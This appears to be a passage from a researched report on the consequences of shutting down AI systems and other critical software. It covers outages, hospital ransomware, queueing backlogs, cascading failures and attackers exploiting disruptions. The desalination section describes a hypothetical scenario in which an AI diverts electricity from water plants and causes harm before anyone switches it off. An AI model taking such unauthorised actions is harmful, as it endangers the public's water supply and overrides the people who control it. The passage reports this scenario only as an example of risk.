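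The main result held when Wu allowed for simultaneous failures at cloud-computing companies and when he identified the traders in other ways. He also found support for it on Base, a cheaper network linked to Ethereum, where the number of contracts that traders created directly fell to 76% of its usual level during OpenAI outages.

Outages also differ from withdrawals in that people expect an outage to end. A programmer who thinks the AI will be back by the evening may do something else until then, so her output on the first day would understate how well she can work without AI. After a permanent withdrawal she would have no reason to wait, but she would also have to manage without AI for months. The customer-support agents mentioned earlier, who still worked faster during outages than they had before getting the assistant, also expected it to come back.

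### Hospitals forced back to paper

The best evidence of physical harm comes from ransomware attacks on hospitals, though these need not involve AI. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays. Staff may lose access to patient records, test results and scans within minutes, and have to work on paper.

The main study is *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026). An earlier working paper with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes the design. The researchers identified 74 cyberattacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and linked them to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They treated harm to patients as an open question, because some research suggests that American hospitals provide more treatment than is useful, so a week of reduced care might do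 little damage.

The number of patients hospitals treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The working paper reports that emergency departments received 26.2% fewer patients by ambulance in that first week, and that revenue from outpatient imaging, such as X-rays and scans, fell by 44.1%. Hospitals treated fewer patients with no measurable change in the number of clinicians providing care.

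In the invented hospital, managers protected emergency care by postponing scheduled operations. In the real hospitals, only unscheduled admissions fell, which was possible because nearby hospitals took most of the patients who would otherwise have come.

The effect on deaths is harder to measure, because a hospital that turns ambulances away also changes which patients it treats. The researchers therefore concentrated on people who were already in hospital when the attack began. Comparing them with patients who had been admitted in the previous five weeks and had left before the attack would be unfair, because anyone still in hospital on a given date is likely to be sicker than someone who has gone home. Even at hospitals that were not attacked, the death rate was 2.8 percentage points higher in the group still in hospital.

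To remove this difference, Neprash and colleagues measured the same gap at similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state and subtracted it. They also adjusted for factors such as patients' age, long-term illnesses and need for intensive care. On this comparison, the attacks raised the in-hospital death rate by 1.27 percentage points, against an average of 3.74%, a relative increase of 34%. When they instead compared the attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, the increase was 1.40 points, or 38%.

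An increase of 1.27 percentage points is about one additional death in hospital for every 80 patients already there when the attack began. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points, so the harm is reasonably well established, but its size is uncertain. The working paper estimated an increase of 0.77 points, using all the hospitals in the state outside the attacked hospital's region for comparison. The published version used only the most similar of these, which is one possible reason for its higher estimate.

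McGlave and colleagues also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, but this measure may be too imprecise to detect one. Or some of the patients may have been close to death, and the attacks changed when or where they died. In that case, the rise in hospital deaths would overstate how many people died who would otherwise have lived.

The average also includes many attacks that caused little or no disruption. News reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care in 31 of the 74, and the working paper found larger increases in deaths in these cases. It also found larger increases among Black patients.

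Ransomware is probably worse for a hospital than losing an AI system would be at present, because it also removes the tools that staff would fall back on. A nurse who loses an AI triage system can still look up a patient's allergies and latest blood results. But a withdrawal could still do more harm than these studies found, because years of relying on an AI could weaken clinicians' judgement, which ransomware leaves intact, and because most of the attacked hospitals had neighbours with working systems.

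### How the cases compare

| Case | Depth | Duration | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | No significant change in total output; nearly a third fewer users closing issues | Measured for four working days only | Large sample, but many users could get round the ban |
| Italy's ban, Bonabi and colleagues | Productivity down 6.4%, and 15.2% among novices | Four weeks of ban, then back to the earlier level | Large sample and longer period; conflicting evidence on novices |
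| AI outages, Wu | A third fewer accounts releasing new trading programs after an eight-hour outage | Still down by a third two days later | Many outages but few releases; AI use inferred from timing |
| Ransomware in US hospitals, Neprash and colleagues | 17–24% fewer patients treated; 34–38% more hospital deaths among those already admitted | Patient numbers recovered within three weeks | Good comparison groups, but hospitals lost far more than an AI |

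None of these cases involves an organisation that had let an AI do an essential job for years, cut the staff who used to do it, and then switched the AI off for good. The longest withdrawal of an AI was Italy's four-week ban, when the AI was new and other tools were available. The studies also measured output, not the backlog of work. A hospital that is treating its usual number of patients again after three weeks may still have three weeks of postponed cases to treat.

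## How backlogs outlast the shutdown

An organisation that is back at full speed still has to handle new work as it arrives, so it can use only its spare capacity to clear the backlog.

Suppose that a bank's fraud team uses an AI system to review suspicious payments, and that 100 payments an hour need a review. The bank switches the AI off, and the team manages 15 an hour by hand. If *a* is the rate at which work arrives, *c* is the rate at which the fallback handles it, and the stop lasts for a time *T*, the backlog at the end is

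(*a* − *c*)*T*.

After eight hours, this comes to 85 × 8 = 680 payments. The bank then brings back a corrected system, and the team can review *m* payments an hour. New payments take up *a* of that, which leaves *m* − *a* for the backlog, so clearing it takes

(*a* − *c*)*T* / (*m* − *a*).

The team needs 68 hours to clear the backlog if *m* is 110, and 13.6 hours if *m* is 150. The same eight-hour stop therefore causes a degraded window of 76 hours at the first bank and under 22 hours at the second. The formula also applies if a bank gives up the AI for good, but *m* is then the rate the team eventually reaches without it.

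### Why lean organisations recover slowly

The first bank normally uses 91% of its capacity and the second uses 67%, which leaves the first with only ten spare reviews an hour and the second with fifty. On an ordinary day the first looks better run because it pays for less idle time.

A little more spare capacity greatly shortens the lean bank's clearing time. Raising *m* from 110 to 120 halves it to 34 hours, as would halving the length of the stop. Doubling the fallback's speed from 15 to 30 reduces it only to 56 hours.

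Average waiting times would not show the difference between the banks. If both review payments in order of arrival, the average delay for payments that arrive during the window is 3.4 hours at each bank, but the lean bank delays 7,600 payments and the other delays 2,160.

These calculations assume that nobody gives up waiting and that staff work at a constant speed. The table shows how many hours each bank would need to clear its backlog when both assumptions are relaxed.

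| | Capacity of 110 an hour | Capacity of 150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 68 | 13.6 |
| Customers cancel 5% of waiting payments every hour | 27 | 9 |
| Tired staff work 5% slower after the restart | 151 | 16 |
| Tired staff work 10% slower after the restart | Never | 19 |

Cancellations shorten the queue, but customers of the lean bank would cancel more than 400 payments, so the bank would recover faster partly because it had less work to do. Some cancelled work may also return as a more serious problem. For example, a patient who gives up on a postponed scan may arrive in the emergency department a month later.

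Fatigue matters much more in the lean bank because it uses up the little spare capacity the team has. A team that slows from 110 reviews an hour to 99 can no longer keep up with new payments, let alone clear the old ones.

Handling urgent cases first changes who waits, but not the size of the backlog or the time needed to clear it, as long as urgent and routine cases take equally long. If ten of the 100 hourly payments are urgent, the fallback can handle all of them and five routine ones. If twenty are urgent, even the urgent queue grows. Routine cases can also become urgent while they wait, so an organisation that always takes urgent cases first may have more and more of them.

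### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

A failure of conventional software shows how a backlog can move from one place to another. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened on 28 August 2023, a public holiday. At 08:32, the system that processes flight plans for NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, received a plan containing two places with the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and one in France. The system could not process the route and shut down. The backup ran the same software and also shut down, all within about 20 seconds.

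The system typically handled 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times, while staff could enter about 60 by hand. They had seven terminals, because manual entry was meant for correcting the few plans that the software rejected. NATS estimated that reaching 80% of the automatic rate by hand would take about 200 more staff, working round the clock for the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year. It also expected them to make more errors. The review panel accepted that hiring them wasn't justified.

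The system always held four hours of processed flight data, which controllers could use at first. But the data went out of date as aircraft changed speed or route, and airlines tend to file more changes during disruption, so the work increased as the capacity to do it fell. Staff gave priority to updating data for flights already in the air, and NATS began limiting departures at 11:00. The review found no safety incidents caused directly by the failure.

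Engineers restored automatic processing at 14:27, after nearly six hours. With 750 plans arriving and 60 handled by hand each hour, the formula gives a backlog of about 4,100. Even at the system's usual peak of 900 an hour, clearing it would have taken 27 hours if new plans kept arriving at the same rate. But NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03, less than four hours after the repair.

Airlines had delayed or cancelled flights, so the flight plans did not pile up as the formula assumes. The backlog now consisted of people, aircraft and crews in the wrong places. About 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled, and another 95,000 waited more than three hours. Alternative flights filled up quickly. If aircraft normally fly 90% full, for example, carrying the passengers from one cancelled day takes nine days of spare seats. Airlines did better than that, partly by putting on rescue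 flights, but some passengers did not get home until the end of the week. Bristol Airport recorded the last effects on 4 September, seven days after the failure.

NATS treated the incident as over when it lifted the restrictions, and ended its conference calls with airlines even earlier. Airlines and airports objected because they were still dealing with the consequences. An organisation that measures only its own queue will think the period of degraded service has ended while its customers are still affected.

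### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. The AI that drives Waymo's robotaxis stayed on, but it needed far more help than usual from the people it can contact when it is uncertain.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and Waymo confirmed reports that they piled up. The resulting delays added to congestion. Waymo introduced the checks when it first put its cars on the road, and was still adapting them to its current scale.

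Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the failed traffic lights, and points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the city's transport planning agency, SFCTA, more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stalled cars also obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Both accounts can be true, since a car that crossed several dark junctions could still stall at a later one.

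Nobody outside Waymo can apply the backlog formula to this case, because the company's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026. The team was probably large enough for scattered requests but too small when much of the fleet needed help at the same time. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, likewise told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software.

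The delays may also have caused further delays. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free them in a particular order. Waymo eventually suspended the service and brought its cars back in waves. The power was still out at that point, so it is unclear from this case whether the queue would have cleared by itself once power returned.

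### Overload that sustains itself

Sometimes a queue does not clear after its cause has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes this pattern in large computer systems as a *metastable failure*, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has ended.

Repeated requests are a common cause of backlogs that outlast a shutdown. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Senders repeat an unanswered request every four steps. The server catches up after a mild surge in demand, but after a severe enough one, it spends so much time answering repeats of requests it has already answered that new requests wait too long and are repeated too. The backlog then grows without limit, even though new requests have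 returned to 30 per step.

The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose that, once the AI is back, 2% of customers with a waiting payment phone the fraud team every hour, and that a call takes as long as a review. With 680 payments waiting, the team takes 13.6 calls an hour. In the lean bank this leaves time for only 96.4 reviews, but 100 new payments arrive, so the queue grows and so does the number of calls. If *r* is the share of customers who call each hour, the tipping point is a backlog of

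(*m* − *a*)/*r*,

which is 10/0.02 = 500 payments. The lean bank passes it just under six hours into the stop. For the bank with a capacity of 150, the tipping point is 2,500 payments, and it clears its 680 in about 16 hours despite the calls.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) derives a more general condition. A system will recover if the factor by which overload multiplies its work, times the factor by which overload shrinks its capacity, stays below the ratio of normal capacity to normal load. That ratio is 1.1 for the lean bank and 1.5 for the other. The paper calls a system *vulnerable* if it can handle its normal load but a large enough shock could tip it into lasting failure. According to the paper, engineers knowingly run systems in this state because it is more efficient.

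One of their examples closely resembles dependence on AI. A database can answer 300 requests a second. Engineers add a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database faces ten times as many requests as it can answer. The cache may then stay empty, because requests time out before the database can answer them. An organisation that has taken on ten times as much work because an AI does most of it would be in a similar position if it switched the AI off.

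Recovering from a metastable failure can require cutting demand well below the level the system used to handle without trouble. In a hypothetical example from Bronson's co-author Charapko (2024), a system with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second runs normally at 750. Once it fails, engineers have to cut the load below 500 before it recovers. The lean bank would similarly have to get its backlog below 500, for example by transferring more than 180 payments to another team.

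Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 of these failures at 11 organisations. The longest lasted over three days. Repeated requests kept more than half of the failures going, and engineers dealt with more than half by turning work away. The sample favours severe outages, since companies rarely publish reports on minor ones.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a more recent case at Amazon's cloud-computing business. A software defect made an important database unreachable from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025 until 2:25 a.m. the next day. The system that starts new virtual servers then had to reconnect to a huge number of physical machines. This took so long that attempts expired before they finished, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. Engineers had no procedure for this, but at 4:14 a.m. they began limiting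 new work and restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. the connections were back. Further backlogs delayed full recovery of the virtual-server service until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after engineers had repaired the original fault.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues think overload is only a symptom of a deeper problem, the order in which a system does its work. In their example, the server can escape the trap without rejecting any requests by handling original requests before repeats. For the bank, this would mean keeping reviewers off the telephones until the queue is under control.

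### When the window could become permanent

All the measured examples of metastable failure here come from computers. Brooker (2021), an engineer who reviewed the original paper on his blog, thought it overstated its novelty, because people in health care and operations research already knew of such problems. This makes it more plausible that organisations of people can get stuck in the same way, but it doesn't show how often they do.

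The window never closes if capacity settles below demand, as it could in the invented hospital after it gives up its AI for good. It may also stay open in an organisation whose staff could meet demand once they were back in practice. Huang and colleagues found that long queues at Twitter filled the computers' memory, so the machines spent more time freeing memory and less time on useful work. Staff with a long queue may similarly spend their day apologising, re-prioritising and correcting rushed mistakes. The backlog also takes up the time they need to relearn old skills and train new colleagues. If exhausted people then resign, *m* falls further. A team whose manager expected it to reach 110 reviews an hour after a month of practice may never reach that rate, because it has no time to practise.

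Even so, a queue of people rarely grows forever, because customers move to another bank, patients go elsewhere or go without care, and demand falls until the fallback can cope. The service is then stable but smaller, and some of the backlogged work never gets done. Switching the old AI back on would avoid this only if it restored enough spare capacity to clear the queue, which it would not do in the lean bank.

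## How a shutdown in one place causes failures elsewhere

Patients who give up on one hospital's queue often join another's, so shutting down an AI system at one hospital can cause problems for people who never used it. The severity of those problems depends partly on the type of system and how people shut it down.

Perez compares machines by what it takes to stop them safely. An escalator is the easiest, because anyone can press the red button and it is usually safe to do so at once, although a needless emergency stop can injure riders. A chemical plant is harder. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. A train's crew also has to coordinate the stop with the rest of the line, or the next train may run into the back of theirs. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required the guard of a stalled train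 to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail. The next train's wheels would set them off, warning its driver.

An AI system that acts through other software can present all of these difficulties at once. In the invented hospital, nurses can stop using the triage ranking immediately, but before switching off the scheduler, staff need to block new bookings and then save the current list. If the hospital will have to turn ambulances away, it also needs to coordinate with dispatchers and the hospitals that will receive those ambulances.

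A shutdown can cause failures elsewhere because something else physically depends on the machine, because its work moves to neighbouring systems, because many organisations share a supplier, or because other systems react to it automatically.

### Physical dependence

In Perez's desalination scenario, halting the AI frees the electricity it had diverted from the plants, but the plants need days to recover, so drinking water doesn't return immediately.

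Whether people run out of water depends on how much is in storage. If the plants' output climbs steadily from zero to normal over five days, the total shortfall is two and a half days' supply. A country with three days' supply in its reservoirs can cover that, but one with two days' supply runs out during the third day, when the plants are making only a little more than half of what people use. Hospitals then have to cut back too. If some power stations need the same water, there may also be less electricity for restarting the plants.

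In this scenario, the AI does the damage before anyone switches it off. But if an AI had been allocating the electricity properly, switching it off with nothing to replace it could also leave the plants without power.

Perez describes a railway accident that involved no AI but shows how stopping one machine can disable another. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions, and the air pressure slowly leaked away. Shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll, and it derailed in the town centre. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

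Shutting down a burning engine was reasonable, and the firefighters had no obvious sign that it was helping to hold the train. Someone who switches off an AI could make the same kind of mistake, particularly if the AI was doing small tasks that nobody had written down. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

### Work that moves to the neighbours

The best measurements of how a shutdown shifts work to neighbouring organisations come from San Diego. On 1 May 2021, ransomware infected a group of four hospitals that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. Staff went back to paper records, ambulances took patients to other hospitals, and the disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments whose own computers were working normally, in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions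 at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*.

| Two neighbouring emergency departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Median stay of patients admitted to hospital | 10 hours 14 minutes | 13 hours 42 minutes | 11 hours 20 minutes |

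Visits rose by only 15%, but the number of people who gave up and left more than doubled. One reason may be that ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, and patients who come by ambulance tend to be sicker and take more time. The neighbouring group declared an internal disaster, which allowed it to turn some ambulances away as well. Across the county, the total time hospitals spent turning ambulances away rose from 27 hours a day to 47, so part of the load shifted again, to hospitals further out.

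Stroke patients did not wait longer for brain scans during the attack. The two departments diagnosed 47 strokes, up from 22 in the four weeks before, but the median time from arrival to scan was 18 minutes, compared with 19 before. The numbers are small, but they suggest that staff prioritized stroke patients and that people with less urgent problems waited or went home.

Dameff and colleagues compared the same departments before, during and after the attack, without a comparison group in another city. Visits may have been rising anyway in the spring of 2021, as the pandemic eased. Using the average of the periods before and after as the baseline reduces the estimated increase in visits during the attack from 15% to about 10%. The lower figure would be too low if the later visits included patients whose care the attack had delayed.

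San Diego's other hospitals still had their computers. A hypothetical region illustrates what might happen if they had not. It has ten hospitals, each treating 85 patients a day with room for 100. They all use the same AI, and a hospital that switches it off can treat only 60. If one hospital switches it off, 25 patients need a place elsewhere, and the other nine hospitals have 135 free places. If three switch it off, 75 patients need a place and there are 105. If four do, 100 patients need a place and there are only 90, so every hospital in the region is full. This assumes patients can travel anywhere in the region and dispatchers know where the free places are, so a real region would probably run out sooner.

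### Suppliers in common

Organisations that have never dealt with each other can lose the same service on the same day. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a review of AI security in essential services, that shared models, software and suppliers create connections that don't appear on a map of pipes and cables. For example, a water company and a bank may both depend on one cloud provider without knowing that they share it.

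Having a second AI supplier offered little help on the morning of 3 September 2026, when three major services had overlapping outages. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some users out of OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time until 8:17. An infrastructure problem caused errors across several of Anthropic's Claude models until 9:16. An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis took down some services of its chatbot, Grok, for about three and a half hours. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to fail together.

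Customers who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT would have had trouble with both for part of that morning. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, still had problems, which it blamed on Grok and Claude (IBTimes Australia, *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*). Google's Gemini seems to have been less affected. Users reported some errors, but Google never confirmed a full outage, so switching to Gemini might have worked.

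It isn't clear whether the ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages had a common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies run systems on its machines, but nobody has confirmed that these shared machines connect the three outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether they coincided by chance or shared a hidden dependency.

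Coincidence is a more plausible explanation for overlapping disruptions than it sounds, but three serious failures in one morning are harder to explain that way. Wu's registry of AI outages lists roughly 900 hours of disruption each for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. Over 15,000 hours, or about 21 months, that is 6% of the time for each company. If the disruptions were independent, both companies would have had one at the same time for about 54 hours. If Grok were equally unreliable, all three would have overlapped for about three hours. However, most disruptions in the registry were probably minor, whereas this one brought more user reports about ChatGPT than any other in over a year.

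A deliberate shutdown can also affect everyone who shares a supplier, depending on which part of the system is shut down. Perez points out that an AI system's program and the model it calls on usually run on different companies' servers. The invented hospital can shut down its own scheduling program without affecting anyone else's access to the model, but if the supplier stops the model from answering requests, every customer loses it, including those whose systems had no fault.

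Conventional software showed the same pattern on 21 October 2026. Researchers using AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations around the world rushed to repair them. According to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, the US cybersecurity agency urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they had. The emergency measures affected banks, airlines, telephone companies and government services, as well as Wikipedia and parts of the BBC. These organisations had good reason to stop, and they stopped at the same time because they all used PHP.

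A run of outages in the United States in November 2026 is harder to interpret. Microsoft's email, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and an internal National Security Agency network all had failures within days of each other. The aviation regulator also halted flights nationwide for more than four hours. L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* lists the official explanations. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect that overwhelmed its servers, JPMorgan a software bug, Apple an internal update, and the security agency routine maintenance. The aviation regulator blamed a data overload and a new router. The transportation secretary said the regulator's new AI tool had played no part, but four days after the halt he also said the root cause was still unclear.

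Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said there had been no cyberattack and that the outages came from organisations repairing and upgrading old systems. Senator Mark Warner thought AI was involved indirectly, because it finds flaws so fast that companies have to fix many of them at once. The companies' accounts only partly support these explanations. Microsoft's defect was in a fix it had begun installing over the summer, but JPMorgan did not say that its bug was related to a security repair.

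Some experts were not reassured. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University asked how companies that didn't know the cause could know it wasn't an attack. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought it very unlikely that a common agent had caused the failures but could not rule it out. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. He gave no calculation, and journalists tend to report outages they would normally ignore once several are in the news.

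The events of October and November are evidence mainly about repairs. A hurried change to a system that many others rely on can cause a new failure, and staff have to make many hurried changes while systems are degraded. The events provide little evidence about how well people manage without an AI, because nobody was withdrawing one.

### Automatic reactions

Other organisations' software may also respond to a stop, and the response can do more damage than the stop. The classic example of automated systems withdrawing together is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices in US financial markets collapsed and recovered within an afternoon. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported their investigation in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

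According to the findings quoted on an LSE blog, a group of mutual funds set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the share prices of large American companies. It used a program with a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Such a rule can go wrong when other traders rapidly pass contracts among themselves, because volume can rise without any new buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program's target for the next is 900. If volume rises to 50,000, the target rises to 4,500.

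As prices fell, automated trading firms began to pull out of the market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises their reasons. Some firms doubted that their systems could handle the volume. Others saw many kinds of investment falling at once and feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some went back to trading by hand, but people could handle only a few securities while volume was rising almost tenfold.

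Each withdrawal protected the firm that withdrew but left fewer buyers for everyone else. Prices then swung further, which gave the remaining firms more reason to leave. In some markets, almost the only offers left were placeholders, which firms post far from the real price because they have to quote something. As a result, some trades were made at a penny and others at $100,000, according to Liberty Street Economics (2012), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Firms returned once they had checked that their data and systems were sound, and by about 3 p.m. the worst-affected prices had returned to their levels before the crash.

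The crash began with a large sale rather than a shutdown, so it is evidence that withdrawals can make a disturbance worse, but not that they can start one. It is still one of the few cases in which many users of automation chose to stop using it at nearly the same time. They had far too few people to take over the work.

Another stop that afternoon seems to have helped. When the price of the futures contract fell sharply, the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. The contract reopened at 1,056.75 and rose by about 40 points in the next three minutes, according to Duffy's (2010) US Senate testimony for CME, which runs the exchange. CME had an interest in defending its safeguards, and prices might have turned anyway. But unlike the firms' separate withdrawals, the pause stopped buyers and sellers in that market together, so nobody was left trying to sell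 to a shrinking group of buyers.

The equivalent problem in an AI shutdown would often be software that misreads missing data. Suppose the invented hospital's scheduler tells ambulance dispatchers every few minutes how many beds are free. If the dispatch software treats a missing number as zero, switching off the scheduler sends every ambulance elsewhere, even though the hospital could still take most of the patients. The Metropolitan Railway similarly required a driver who heard an explosion under his wheels and then received no further signal to assume danger. That was sensible on a railway, where a driver who is unsure should usually stop, but in an ambulance service assuming the worst can overload the next hospital.

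People also react when they are told nothing. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage on the London Underground at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but no one told them so, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

### Why many stops stay local

Most shutdowns have less dramatic effects. In the ransomware study by Neprash and colleagues, news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care in fewer than half of the attacks. In August 2013, an overloaded system stopped trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange for just over three hours, and the exchange's main index ended the day only about 0.2% above its level during the halt. Researchers and journalists also have little reason to write about a shutdown that nobody outside the building noticed. The cases in this section therefore show how a shutdown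 can cause failures elsewhere, but not how often that happens.

A shutdown tends to stay local if there is enough slack to last until the service returns. Slack can be water in a reservoir, free hospital beds, a supplier with separate equipment, or time for someone to check what has happened before reacting. This is why a five-second pause and a month without computers have such different effects, and why the same shutdown can be harmless in one place and serious in another.

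Longer shutdowns are more likely to cause failures elsewhere because reserves run out. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill probably caused some of this damage, but an idle rig costs money every day, so a company that could survive a week's suspension might not survive six months.

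The spare capacity that kept past failures from spreading may also shrink as organisations come to rely on AI. AI schedulers are attractive partly because they can fill beds that would otherwise stand empty. Suppose the ten hospitals in the imagined region each have room for 100 patients a day and use AI to treat 95 instead of 85. If one hospital switches off the AI and drops to 60, the others have 45 free places for its 35 extra patients. If two switch it off, 70 patients need a place and only 40 are free. At the old level of 85 patients, four hospitals would have to switch off the AI before the region ran out of places.

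## How criminals and hostile states can exploit the period

Staff who are covering for an AI have less time to watch for fraud and intrusion, and some attackers will take advantage of that. They may be opportunists who notice the disruption, or they may have planned ahead and already be inside the organisation's systems, waiting for a disruption or getting ready to cause one.

None of the attacks in this section followed an AI shutdown. The evidence comes from a failure of ordinary software, ransomware, and attacks on Ukraine's power grid, so it concerns disruption in general.

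### Fraud after the CrowdStrike failure

At about 1 a.m. Eastern time on 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike began disabling Windows computers around the world. Microsoft later estimated that it affected 8.5 million. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published its first alert, *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), at 11:30 that morning, about ten and a half hours after the failure began. By then the agency had already seen criminals using the failure for phishing (sending messages that trick people into revealing passwords or installing malicious software).

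CrowdStrike's customers were easier to deceive during the outage because they were hoping to hear from the company. Normally, an unexpected call from its support team would have seemed suspicious. *CrowdStrike customers targeted by threat actors using fake help websites* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2024) reported that fraudsters impersonated the company's staff by phone and email and offered malicious products as help with the recovery. Some posed as independent researchers who had evidence of a cyberattack. CISA stated in its alert that the cause was not malicious, but a customer whose computer was down could not easily check what a persuasive caller told them. A week later, *CrowdStrike Falcon Outage Exploited for Social Engineering* (Center for Internet Security, 2024) reported similar lures while American state and local governments were still restoring their systems.

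The same trick could work on the invented hospital. Three days after the director switches off the scheduler, a man phones the booking office, says he works for the supplier and offers a program that will recover the lost bookings. The clerk has 300 patients to call and has never met anyone from the supplier. Normally she would ask the IT department, but its staff are busy rebuilding the bed list.

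The hospital may also be borrowing nurses and giving them computer accounts in a hurry. This is risky because attackers most often get in through somebody's account. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, covers 661 incidents the company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. It traces two-thirds of them to stolen or guessed passwords and similar failures of identity checks. In 59% of cases, the organisation lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code.

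The CrowdStrike warnings are good evidence of how fast opportunists react, but they don't include the number of people defrauded or the amount of money lost.

### When ransomware attackers strike

Criminals who use ransomware can choose when to lock their victims' computers. In August 2021, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends* that they had seen an increase in damaging attacks when offices were closed. Most of the later figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Sophos and Bi.Zone each used their own casework, and Bi.Zone's figures appear in CNews' *Bi.Zone* (2026), a Russian news report. Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) relies on a survey in ten countries, in which victims reported when they were attacked.

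| Source | Share of ransomware attacks | Share expected if timing were random |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 88% outside working hours | 70% |
| CNews | 37% on Sundays | 14% |
| CNews | More than 18% on the 15 public holidays of 2025 that fell on weekdays | 4% |
| Semperis | 52% on a weekend or holiday | About 30% |

The 88% figure partly reflects how few hours count as working hours (8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday), which make up only 50 of the 168 hours in a week. Even so, an attack was about three times as likely in an hour outside working hours as in an hour within them. Sophos found attacks spread almost evenly over the days of the week, which conflicts with the other two sources. In its data, night matters more than the weekend, and 37% of the attacks it could time began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. Some of these attackers may have been working during the day in other time zones.

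Bi.Zone's head of incident response thinks attackers choose days off because IT and security staff are away and cannot react quickly. That fits what victims told Semperis. Among organisations with a security operations centre (a team that watches for intrusions), 78% cut its staffing by at least half at weekends and on holidays.

The period after AI systems are switched off differs from a weekend because more people than usual may be at work, but they are busy with other things and it may be unclear who is in charge of what. Mergers and layoffs are a closer comparison, and in the same survey, 60% of attacks came after an event of this kind. Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director who advises Semperis, said that such events blur accountability and are "exactly the environment ransomware groups thrive on". But the survey has no figure for how many organisations went through a merger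 or layoffs without being attacked, and large companies reorganise often, so the 60% could be mostly coincidence.

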